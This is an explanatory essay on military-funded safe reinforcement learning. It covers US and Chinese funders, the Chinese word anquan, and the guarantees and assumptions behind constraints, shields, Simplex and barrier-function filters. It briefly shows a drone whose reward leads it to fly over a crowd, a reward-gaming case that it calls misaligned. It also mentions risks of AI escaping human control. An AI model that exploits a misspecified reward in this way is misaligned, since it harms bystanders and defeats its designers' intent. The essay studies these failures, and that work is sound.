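# What "safe" means in military-funded reinforcement learning and autonomy research

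## Reinforcement learning, its military funders and the word "safe"

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains machines by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Researchers have used it to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. Armed forces fund it too, mainly because an aircraft, a boat or a group of drones often has to choose its next move faster than a remote operator could, or without a radio link to one. Researchers on military-funded projects often call their systems safe, constrained or reliable. Those words have several meanings, some of which have little to do with protecting people, and the Chinese word for "safe" has a broader meaning than the English one.

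### A drone that learns to reach a point

Suppose a small drone has to fly to a marked point. Its state at each moment is its position, speed and battery charge. In each state it takes an action, such as spinning one rotor faster than the others. The designer writes a reward, a rule that scores each step, for example 100 points on arrival and minus 1 for every second in the air. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers.

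If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The value is an expectation because gusts and sensor errors make every flight different.

The drone learns to fly without being shown how. Its first policy chooses actions almost at random, which would soon crash a real drone, so engineers run the early flights in a simulator, a program that computes how the drone would move. Over thousands of simulated flights, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that came before high total rewards. Engineers then load the finished policy onto a real drone, where it may fail if the simulator had the wind or the motor response wrong, because training fitted the policy only to the simulation.

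Suppose a crowd stands on the straight line to the target. With no discounting (γ = 1), a direct flight of 10 seconds earns 90 points, and a 16-second detour around the crowd earns 84. Training will favour the direct flight because no term in the reward concerns people. The designer can add a penalty for crossing the crowd, but a penalty of 5 still leaves the direct flight ahead, by 85 to 84. A penalty of 10 makes the detour better. If the designer later doubles the deduction for each second to speed up the drone, with the penalty still at 10, the direct flight scores higher again, by 70 to 68. Researchers who want a firmer limit measure crowd crossings separately from the reward and cap them (a constrained Markov decision process), or add a safety filter that replaces forbidden actions during the flight.

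Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend, even when nobody has written those intentions down. The drone that crosses the crowd gets the highest possible score but is misaligned, because its designer never wanted that route. The designer of a weapon, its user and society may want different things, so anyone who calls the weapon aligned has to say whose intentions it follows.

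### Who pays

"Military-funded" can describe a defence agency's grant to a university group, work by scientists in a military laboratory, research at a university run by the armed forces or supervised by a defence-related ministry, or a contract to build a weapon.

In the United States, much of the money for this research comes through four organisations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers set a goal, usually for a few years, and pay universities and companies to reach it. The Air Force Research Laboratory employs its own scientists and also gives grants for basic research, as the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office do for their services. The prefix of a grant number often identifies the funder: N00014 for the Office of Naval Research, W911NF for the Army Research Office and FA9550 for the air force's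 basic-research arm. The prefix can mislead, though, because DARPA often asks another office to manage its contracts.

Much of this work is deliberately published in open journals. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) traces the practice to a 1985 presidential directive that leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and controls the rest through classification.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The National University of Defense Technology reports directly to the commission. One of the university's laboratories studies precision guidance and automatic target recognition, according to Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*. Programmes under the commission's equipment department and under the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND),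 a government agency, also fund defence research. Chinese authors may thank these programmes in the same sentence as the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's ordinary civilian funder.

Between the military academies and the civilian universities stand the "Seven Sons of National Defense":

- Beihang University
- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
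- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology
- Northwestern Polytechnical University

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications and software as well as the defence industry, supervises all seven. Murphy found that it funds them, decides or attends the appointment of their leaders, and sends officials to their main meetings. SASTIND has said publicly that it concentrates its support for higher education on the seven, without making clear what that support is. It also has "joint construction" agreements with dozens of other universities, giving them money and taking some part in decisions. This kind of agreement began as a civilian reform in Guangdong in the 1990s, and the ministries of agriculture and health have also used it.

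Other states have their own channels for funding military research. Britain's Ministry of Defence conducts and commissions research through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the European Union uses the European Defence Fund to pay for joint projects by companies and institutes.

### What a funding line proves

Most papers acknowledge their funders at the end. These acknowledgements are good evidence of who provided money but poor evidence of what it was for. One grant may last several years and support a dozen papers, some of them far from the original proposal, and one paper may list five grants without specifying which work each supported. An air force office might fund a proof about constrained learning because it wants aircraft that do not crash or because it wants more trained people in the field, and the acknowledgement would be the same in either case. A missing acknowledgement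 proves little either, since a company that builds weapons can publish research it funded itself.

An author's affiliation is even weaker evidence, because it does not establish a payment. The Seven Sons are large engineering universities. In the database that Murphy searched, more than 35,000 papers had only Beihang authors, and electrical engineering and materials science accounted for the most papers at nearly all seven schools. Beihang is also listed as a drafter of China's national standard for generative AI services, alongside Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but that does not make the standard a weapons project.

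Murphy's method also misses some military links. By his account, more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for confidential weapons research, and some of that work never reaches a journal. The database he used covers only English-language papers and lists each author's current employer, but not earlier training or formal agreements between institutions.

Affiliation is still some evidence of a paper's purpose. A disproportionate share of Seven Sons graduates go to work for defence contractors, and Murphy concludes that working with these schools carries a heightened risk. He also advises judging each case by the project, the people and the field. Harbin Engineering University shows why the field helps. It is the only one of the seven that publishes heavily on marine engineering, and the Chinese navy is a partner in its joint construction agreement. A paper's contents are usually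 the best guide to its purpose. If a simulated drone has to dodge a missile or hold a target in its sights, the military purpose is fairly clear even without the acknowledgements.

### Five meanings of "safe"

The same drone can be safe in at least five senses, and they differ in whose harm they count.

| "Safe" means that the machine | For the drone | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| stays within physical limits | It keeps its height and speed within set bounds and hits nothing | The machine's, and that of anyone it might strike |
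| survives the enemy | It avoids radar, missiles and jamming | The machine's and its own side's |
| does what its specification demands | It reaches the point in, say, 99 flights out of 100 | The user's; other people's only if the specification includes them |
| stays under command | It turns back when the operator orders it to | That of the commander or state that could lose control |
| does not harm people outside the mission | It goes around the crowd | That of civilians and other bystanders |

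Engineering standards give a starting point for sorting these senses of "safe". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) cites the international definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It adds a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns harm a system does to its environment, while security concerns harm the environment does to the system. By this rule, going around the crowd is plainly safety, and surviving the enemy is closer to security. Meeting a specification and obeying orders don't specify either direction of harm. A missile that strikes the coordinates its crew entered has met its specification and followed its orders, whether those coordinates belong to a radar station or a hospital.

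Zhao describes safety in terms of intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission. For a train or an infusion pump, including the mission rarely matters, because protecting the mission usually means protecting people. But a weapon's mission may be to destroy something, and a designer who counts a failed attack as a harm can make the system "safer" in a way that leaves everyone near the target worse off.

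The senses of "safe" can also conflict in a single machine. A drone that flies very low to avoid radar has less clearance above the ground. A drone that ignores radio signals so that an enemy can't hijack it is harder for its own commander to recall.

What staying under command means depends heavily on who commands. China's leaders have long prized central control of the armed forces, and Kania reasoned in 2020 that they might be reluctant to hand decisions to individual officers, let alone machines, for fear of weakening the Party's "absolute command". An engineer might want the same restraint for a different reason, such as the risk of a software fault. Kania expected the Chinese military to keep people involved in the near term, largely because the technology required it, and found that debate about meaningful human control was less developed in Chinese military writing than in American.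 She also saw a risk that China's forces, in a hurry to catch up, would field weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in real operations. Her paper is more than six years old and offers little information about present equipment, but protecting the Party's authority is still different from protecting people.

### Anquan

The common Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, marking a shift in focus towards national security and criminal misuse. In a Chinese text that uses anquan for both words, the two names would be identical.

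Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, argues that the overlap affects engineering as well as translation. He imagines a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the car's perception settings. This security failure invalidates the makers' safety claim. If the review documents call both matters anquan problems, the reviewers may ask for a better hazard analysis without asking who might attack the car. Zhao proposes using a separate word for security, anbao (安保), in new papers and textbooks, while keeping the names of existing laws and standards. Chinese engineers already know the difference, as he acknowledges, but they have to explain it each time.

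Translators of Chinese AI documents differ on whether to write "safety" or "security". The generative AI standard that Beihang helped to draft took effect in November 2025, and its Chinese drafters gave it an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "safety" instead, on the ground that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security implications" in a passage about Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's concerns about AI, topics that most English-speaking researchers would classify as safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever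 the context does not make clear which is meant.

Anquan also has a political sense that neither English word conveys well. Decoding China, a reference site on Chinese political terms, cites the National Security Law of 2015, which defines state security as the relative absence of threats to, among other things, the state's power to govern, its unity and the welfare of the people. This definition puts harm to the Party-state first. The generative AI standard does the same. Violations of "core socialist values" head its list of 31 risks, notes Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media. A service passes the standard's output test if at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

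Observers disagree about whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are growing closer. According to Sheehan, when Chinese leaders used to call for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Then prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, began to warn of catastrophic risks, and in July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Party placed this call near passages on food, drugs and biosafety, and dealt with online content in a separate section. Sheehan thinks this placement suggests a concern with large-scale threats to the public, though he found later official commentary mixed.

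Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, reported that China's main AI standards body issued the second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025. It covered catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version, issued a year earlier. Those risks include loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some may take this as the journal's own view, and that it did not call for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describe Chinese experts as sceptical of a slowdown but not dismissive, much like their American counterparts.

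Colville thinks the convergence is partly imagined. Some Western analysts saw a sign of agreement when seventeen Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, but ten of those companies also contributed to the standard with socialist values at the top. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two gave stock replies that named none. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee argues that the two countries are having different arguments, with Americans weighing speed against safety and Chinese officials weighing it against political control. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

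Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different documents. The 2025 framework is non-binding guidance, whereas a company must meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch a chatbot in China, and those standards still give priority to political content. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge this, and expect content control to remain the top priority even as attention to other risks grows. The evidence supports a modest version of convergence, in which Chinese authorities pay more attention to the dangers that worry Western researchers without giving their own concerns lower priority.

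Almost all of it concerns civilian AI, especially chatbots and large models. On the military side, SCSP finds little sign in public Chinese doctrine of a group that favors restraint. Chinese engineers nonetheless use the same word for their drones. Their term for "safe reinforcement learning" is anquan qianghua xuexi (安全强化学习), in which anquan may mean avoiding a collision, an interception or a breach of orders. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the cost function in a paper's equations, but not from its title in either language.

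## Theory: what constraints, shields and safety filters guarantee

A cost function scores harm the way a reward scores success. For a drone, it might record 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 at every other step. Researchers limit this cost more or less strictly. The loosest method subtracts it from the reward. Stricter methods cap its average over many flights, or the probability that it gets too high on any one flight. The strictest keeps the drone out of forbidden states. Researchers may call the result "safe" in every case, but only the strictest method rules out a crash, and only if its assumptions about the drone and its surroundings are true.

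### A penalty in the reward

With a penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) − λC(π)

Here π is the policy, and J(π) and C(π) are the expected discounted totals of its rewards and costs. The designer chooses λ, the number of reward points subtracted per unit of cost. As with the drone and the crowd, a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the cost.

Choosing the penalty weight λ is hard. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With λ = 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred a very high cost. With λ = 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. This kind of reward design also does not guarantee safety once the system is in operation, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*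 (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey led from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the price with a limit. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose engineers have two policies for a delivery drone. Policy A earns 100 points per flight on average and crashes in 2% of flights. Policy B earns 90 and crashes in 0.5%. The limit is 1%, and there is no discounting, so C(π) is the crash rate. Only B meets the limit, but the engineers can average more than 90 points by choosing between the policies at random before each flight. If they fly A with probability p and B otherwise, the crash rate is 2p + 0.5(1 − p) percent, which reaches 1% at p = 1/3. Flying A one time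 in three earns 93.3 points on average, the most that any mixture of the two can earn within the limit.

This mixture "satisfies the constraint", yet its operator should expect 5 crashes in 500 flights, about two thirds of them on flights that use A, a policy that would break the limit if used alone. The constraint applies to the average, so it does not protect the people under a particular flight.

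A fixed penalty cannot single out the mixture. At λ = 667 points per crash, A and B both score 86.7. At any lower price A scores higher, and at any higher price B does. A Lagrange multiplier is a price that the algorithm adjusts during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the price λ moves. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10,000, and each round of training finds the better of A and B at the current price. A is better for the first seven rounds, and each round adds 100 to the price. When the price reaches 700, B becomes better, and each round that picks B lowers the price by 50. After that the price cycles through 650, 750 and 700, so training picks A once and B twice in every three rounds, which is the right mixture.

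However, all of the first seven rounds broke the limit, which does no damage in a simulator but would on a real drone. Achiam and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian method guarantees compliance only for the policy at the end of training. In one of their runs, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates in. The quantity being limited then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit, but could greatly reduce its reward. Researchers are still working on the problem, and have also applied Lagrangian methods to language models. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method meant to approach the limit without oscillating.

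Discounting creates another gap, because late crashes count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the cost. A policy that crashed at step 500 of every flight would satisfy a cost limit of 0.01.

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
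2. Use the records to estimate how small changes to the policy would alter both totals. These are only estimates: *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent successor, notes that records from one policy cannot give the exact totals for another.
3. Choose the change with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is at most d and which keeps the new policy close to the old one. The measure of closeness is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, and it must not exceed a small number δ.
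4. If no such change exists because an earlier error put the policy too far over the limit, make a change that only reduces the cost.

For an exact version of step 3, they proved that

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of a single action would change the expected future cost. The second term is how far the new policy might exceed the limit. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it equals about 1,400ε. If the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the flight, the expected cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0007.

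In simulation, CPO did much better than this worst case, keeping the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simplest tasks and near it in the others. But the working algorithm approximates the update in the proof, so its inventors added a safety margin. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) says that the approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps may not always work well in practice.

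### A limit on the probability of violation

An average can conceal rare disasters. Suppose a drone may spend an average of one second per flight above a busy road. One policy spends exactly one second there on every flight. Another avoids the road on 99 flights and hovers over it for 100 seconds on the hundredth. Both meet the limit. A chance constraint tells them apart:

Pr(X > b) ≤ q

Here Pr is probability, X is the total cost of one flight, b is the highest total cost the designer will tolerate on one flight, and q is the highest acceptable probability of X exceeding b. If no more than 0.5% of flights may spend over 10 seconds above the road, the first policy passes and the second fails. If a crash has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the chance constraint and the expected-cost limit are the same, so the mixture of A and B meets both.

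Measuring a small probability takes many flights. An engineer can instead use the average cost m and its standard deviation s, which are easier to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, states that

Pr(X ≥ m + k) ≤ s² / (s² + k²)

for any positive k. For the policy that hovers over the road once in 100 flights, m is 1 and s² is 99, so the chance of spending 10 seconds or more there is at most 55%. The true figure is 1%. The inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of costs, which makes it very cautious, and an engineer who relies on it will reject some acceptable policies.

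Testing alone cannot establish that a failure is extremely rare. About 300 flights without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below 1%. Hobbs and colleagues write that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that at the same confidence would take around three billion hours without a failure. For requirements this strict, engineers need an argument based on how the machine works.

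### A limit that holds in every state

The strictest requirement is

φ(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every time t

where sₜ is the machine's state and φ is a function that is negative in forbidden states. For a spacecraft approaching another to dock, φ could simply be the distance x between them, since a negative distance would mean that it had driven into its target.

A machine that obeys this limit now may be unable to keep obeying it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but will. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where φ is nonnegative, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep φ nonnegative indefinitely. A machine that starts in the safe set stays there, a property mathematicians call forward invariance.

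For docking, the safe set follows from school physics. A spacecraft with closing speed v and maximum braking a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It is safe if that is no more than the distance left:

v² ≤ 2ax

With a = 0.05 m/s², the highest safe speed at 100 m from the target is √10, or 3.16 m/s. At 50 m it is √5, or 2.24 m/s. A craft moving at 3 m/s at 50 m is within the constraint set but outside the safe set. It needs 90 m to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the target at 2 m/s.

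A safety filter is meant to keep a learned policy inside the safe set. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the usual two-part arrangement. The primary controller is designed for performance and can be an unverified neural network. The filter passes on the controller's commands when they are safe and changes them when they are not. Engineers can therefore concentrate their checks on the filter and need not repeat them each time the network is retrained.

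### Shields

Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains them with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning system controls the valve and tries to save energy.

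Building and using the shield takes five steps:

1. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for ideas such as "always" and "at the next step". Software turns them into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that detects any broken rule.
2. The designer makes a coarse model of the tank that gives the range of possible flows. The exact flows can remain unknown.
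3. Software combines the two into a game. One player sets the valve and the other changes the water level in any way the model allows. The first player loses if a rule is broken.
4. Software finds every position from which the first player can avoid losing for ever, whatever the other player does.
5. During training and use, the shield blocks any action that might lead outside those positions.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in during that time while none flows out. From 93 litres the level would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. The 93-litre limit follows from looking three seconds ahead and was not written into the rules.

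A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. With replacement, the learner may never learn which of its choices were unsafe, in which case engineers have to leave the shield running after training. In the paper's tests, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

The proof covers only tanks that behave as the model allows. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would still have worked as designed, because in the game any departure from the model counts as a win for the player controlling the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, and argue that this is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the surroundings.

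They also define safe RL as learning the best policy while obeying a given specification, so a shield enforces whatever the specification contains. One of their tests used *Seaquest*, an Atari game of underwater combat in which the player's submarine picks up divers and avoids or destroys other objects. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. Neither rule covered what the submarine destroyed. The shielded player obeyed both rules and scored as well as it had without the shield.

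### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex design pairs the unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers trust. At each step the filter predicts the state that the proposed command would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the command on; otherwise it switches to the backup.

Suppose the docking craft is at 100 m, closing at 3.00 m/s, and its policy proposes accelerating towards the target at 0.05 m/s² for the next second. That would bring it to 96.98 m at 3.05 m/s. The highest safe speed there is 3.11 m/s, so the filter accepts. The policy then proposes the same acceleration for another second, which would bring the craft to 93.90 m at 3.10 m/s. The highest safe speed there is 3.06 m/s, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes at full power. The craft arrives at 93.95 m at 3.00 m/s, just inside the safe set.

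The proof assumes that the craft starts in the safe set. Every command that the filter accepts keeps it there, and so does every second of full braking. The craft therefore never leaves the set, even if the policy is random or malicious.

Many machines are too complicated for anyone to write down the whole safe set. The filter can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it reaches a smaller region already known to be safe. This might be a standstill for a car, or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. Small errors in the model affect the result more the longer the simulation runs.

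Hobbs and colleagues use the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as their main example of this design. Its backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g climb. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm" (to the pilot, the aircraft or its components), "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". One reason to put collisions last is that the system protects nobody if pilots switch it off, and one pilot said in a study that a single false activation would probably make them do so.

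### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter intervenes abruptly, which can wear out equipment or jolt passengers. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For docking,

h = 2ax − v²

A barrier filter requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive number chosen by the engineer. Well inside the safe set h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, so the craft cannot cross. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. Engineers call this calculation a quadratic program, because it minimises the square of the difference.

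Let u be the craft's acceleration towards the target, between −0.05 and 0.05 m/s². The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −2v(a + u). The condition becomes

u ≤ kh/(2v) − a

At 100 m and 3.00 m/s, h is 10 − 9 = 1. With k = 0.1 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 0.1/6 − 0.05, or −0.033 m/s². The filter therefore replaces a proposed acceleration of 0.05 with braking at 0.033, but leaves a proposal to brake at 0.04 unchanged. The Simplex filter allowed full acceleration from the same position and then had to brake at full power a second later. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated both designs on the same braking problem, with the barrier filters acting more smoothly and slightly more cautiously.

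Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. The function must account for the craft's braking power, as 2ax − v² does. The distance x alone is not enough, because its rate of change is −v, which a thruster cannot change instantly.

A barrier filter can also keep a machine safe while preventing it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create new resting points that attract the machine and hold it there. A drone with a round tower between it and its target might fly up to the tower and hover without ever reaching the target, because its policy keeps pushing forward and the filter keeps cancelling the push. Hobbs and colleagues likewise separate safety from reliability and assign a filter only the task of safety.

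### Several limits at once

Two limits that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the docking craft must brake at 0.04 m/s² or more to avoid hitting its target, but another craft is following so closely that it will hit the docking craft from behind if the braking exceeds 0.03 m/s². No command satisfies both limits, so the quadratic program has no solution.

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small satellite with six limits on how it turns. The satellite must keep a sensor pointed at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, face its antenna towards the Earth, keep one side below 10 °C and keep its battery charged. It must also limit how fast it rotates and how fast its reaction wheels spin to turn it.

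The antenna limit caused the most conflicts, so the researchers relaxed it by adding a slack variable, a number that lets the program break a limit, but with a penalty so large that it does so only when there is no other solution. A brief lapse is acceptable because satellites communicate with ground stations only at certain times. In one run, the satellite broke the antenna limit at about 1,100 seconds. When the researchers moved the slack variable to the sensor limit and repeated the run, the satellite broke that limit at about 1,800 seconds. A person had to decide which limit mattered less, and the program applied that decision.

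They also ran 5,000 simulations from random starting points inside the limits, each covering about a third of an orbit. The satellite kept to every limit in 98.32% of them, not counting the antenna limit, which the program was allowed to break. Of the other 84 runs, 35 broke one limit, 29 broke two, 18 broke three and 2 broke four. In 43 of these runs the satellite broke the sensor limit, which could mean a sensor pointed too close to the Sun. Failures were more common when the wheels started near their top speed, which left them little room to turn the satellite.

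The conditions were favourable because the simulation had perfect measurements and no disturbances, and no primary controller pushed the satellite towards breaking a limit in these 5,000 runs. In one separate run with an aggressive controller, the filter kept the satellite within every limit except the antenna's. If the program found no solution, the software passed the original command through unfiltered.

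If the guarantee had held, no run starting in the safe set would have failed. The proof for a barrier filter requires that every state in that set have at least one command that satisfies all the limits at once. McQuinn and colleagues checked that each run started within the limits, but did not prove that such a command would always exist afterwards. Their 98.32% is a good test result for a difficult problem, and it describes the starting points and conditions they sampled.

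### What the guarantees assume

Suppose the docking craft is 100 m from its target and closing at 3.16 m/s, the highest safe speed. The filter applies full braking, and the craft should stop just as it reaches the target. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The craft is 25% heavier than the engineers thought, so it brakes at 0.04 m/s² | It hits the target at 1.4 m/s |
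| The sensors are accurate | The true distance is 90 m | It hits at 1.0 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within known bounds | A leaking valve pushes it towards the target at 0.02 m/s² | It hits at 2.0 m/s |
| The controls are strong enough | Half of the braking thrusters fail | It hits at 2.2 m/s |
| Someone could write the limit down | The limit covers collisions only, but the braking thrusters blow exhaust onto the target's solar panels | It stops in time and damages the panels |

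Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If they expect pushes of up to 0.01 m/s², they can use v² ≤ 2(a − 0.01)x, which lowers the highest safe speed at 100 m from 3.16 to 2.83 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory of barrier functions to machines whose real motion differs from the model. Every such method gives up some speed for a safety margin, and the guarantee no longer holds if a push exceeds that margin, as one of 0.02 m/s² would here.

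Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety filter adds components that can fail and gives attackers more ways in. If an F-16's navigation unit reported the wrong orientation, the collision-avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers added checks to stop the system from acting on bad data. Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?", since a second filter to guard the first would need a third. One answer is to keep the switching logic and the backup controller simple enough to verify completely.

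Limits on average cost depend on a different assumption, that flights after training resemble those during it. Suppose policy A crashes in 5% of flights during a windy season instead of 2%. The mixture that met the 1% limit exactly now crashes in 2% of flights, and the system doesn't adjust because training has ended. A safety filter at least keeps checking the machine's state during use.

The assumption about writing the limit down is the hardest to test, because no sensor can detect a missing rule. Limits on distance, speed and temperature are easy to put into an equation, but rules such as "do not frighten the people below" and "attack only lawful targets" are not. The choice of limits also determines whose harm counts. Hobbs and colleagues, like Zhao, include mission failure among the losses that safety should prevent, so a proof that a weapon is safe could include proof that it reaches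 its target. The docking filter would work the same way whether or not the other satellite's owner had agreed to the docking.

### Who paid for the founding papers

Some of these ideas have no visible military funding. Achiam and colleagues thank the engineering company Siemens, the automated-driving research programme Berkeley Deep Drive, and the National Science Foundation, whose money came through a university research team on computer security. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), a core paper on barrier functions, tests them on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in cars, but that subject does not show who funded the work.

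The shielding paper had both military and civilian funding, which its acknowledgement lists author by author. The Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA and the Army Research Office supported two authors at the University of Texas. The DARPA grant number begins with W911NF, the Army Research Office's prefix. The National Science Foundation supported one of these Texas authors and a third colleague there. The Austrian Science Fund supported two authors in Graz, and a German government programme for universities supported one in Bremen. The paper built on a 2015 method for shielding systems that do not learn, which both Graz authors had helped invent.

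The US military's role is clearer in the spacecraft work. The Department of Defense paid for McQuinn and colleagues' study through an Air Force Research Laboratory programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft. The study uses the same equations that Ames and colleagues used for cars. Hobbs and colleagues list barrier-function filters in walking exoskeletons, rehabilitation bicycles, robot arms and aircraft collision avoidance.

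## Simulation experiments: training with and without a safety filter

Engineers want to know how well a policy behaves without its safety filter, because filters can fail and crews can switch them off. This matters more if the filter also runs during training, because it corrects the policy's mistakes before they do damage, and the policy may never learn to avoid them.

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy many times with and without a filter, then remove the filter and count the failures. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) did this with 880 policies. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. The team came from Vanderbilt University, the research organisation Parallax Advanced Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

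The team was partly responding to earlier research on safe RL. When they tried to reproduce published results, they found comparisons that favoured the safe method. Some researchers had given the safe learner easier starting positions, or had tuned its settings but left the ordinary learner's at their defaults. Others had made the ordinary learner continue after a crash, so it had to learn to recover from crashes that no real machine would survive. Once the team corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

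### Eighty-eight ways to train a policy

The study used three tasks. In the simplest, a motor had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving any faster counted as a crash. The spacecraft also had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached the target, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.30 m/s at 50. One spacecraft task took place in two dimensions and the other in three.

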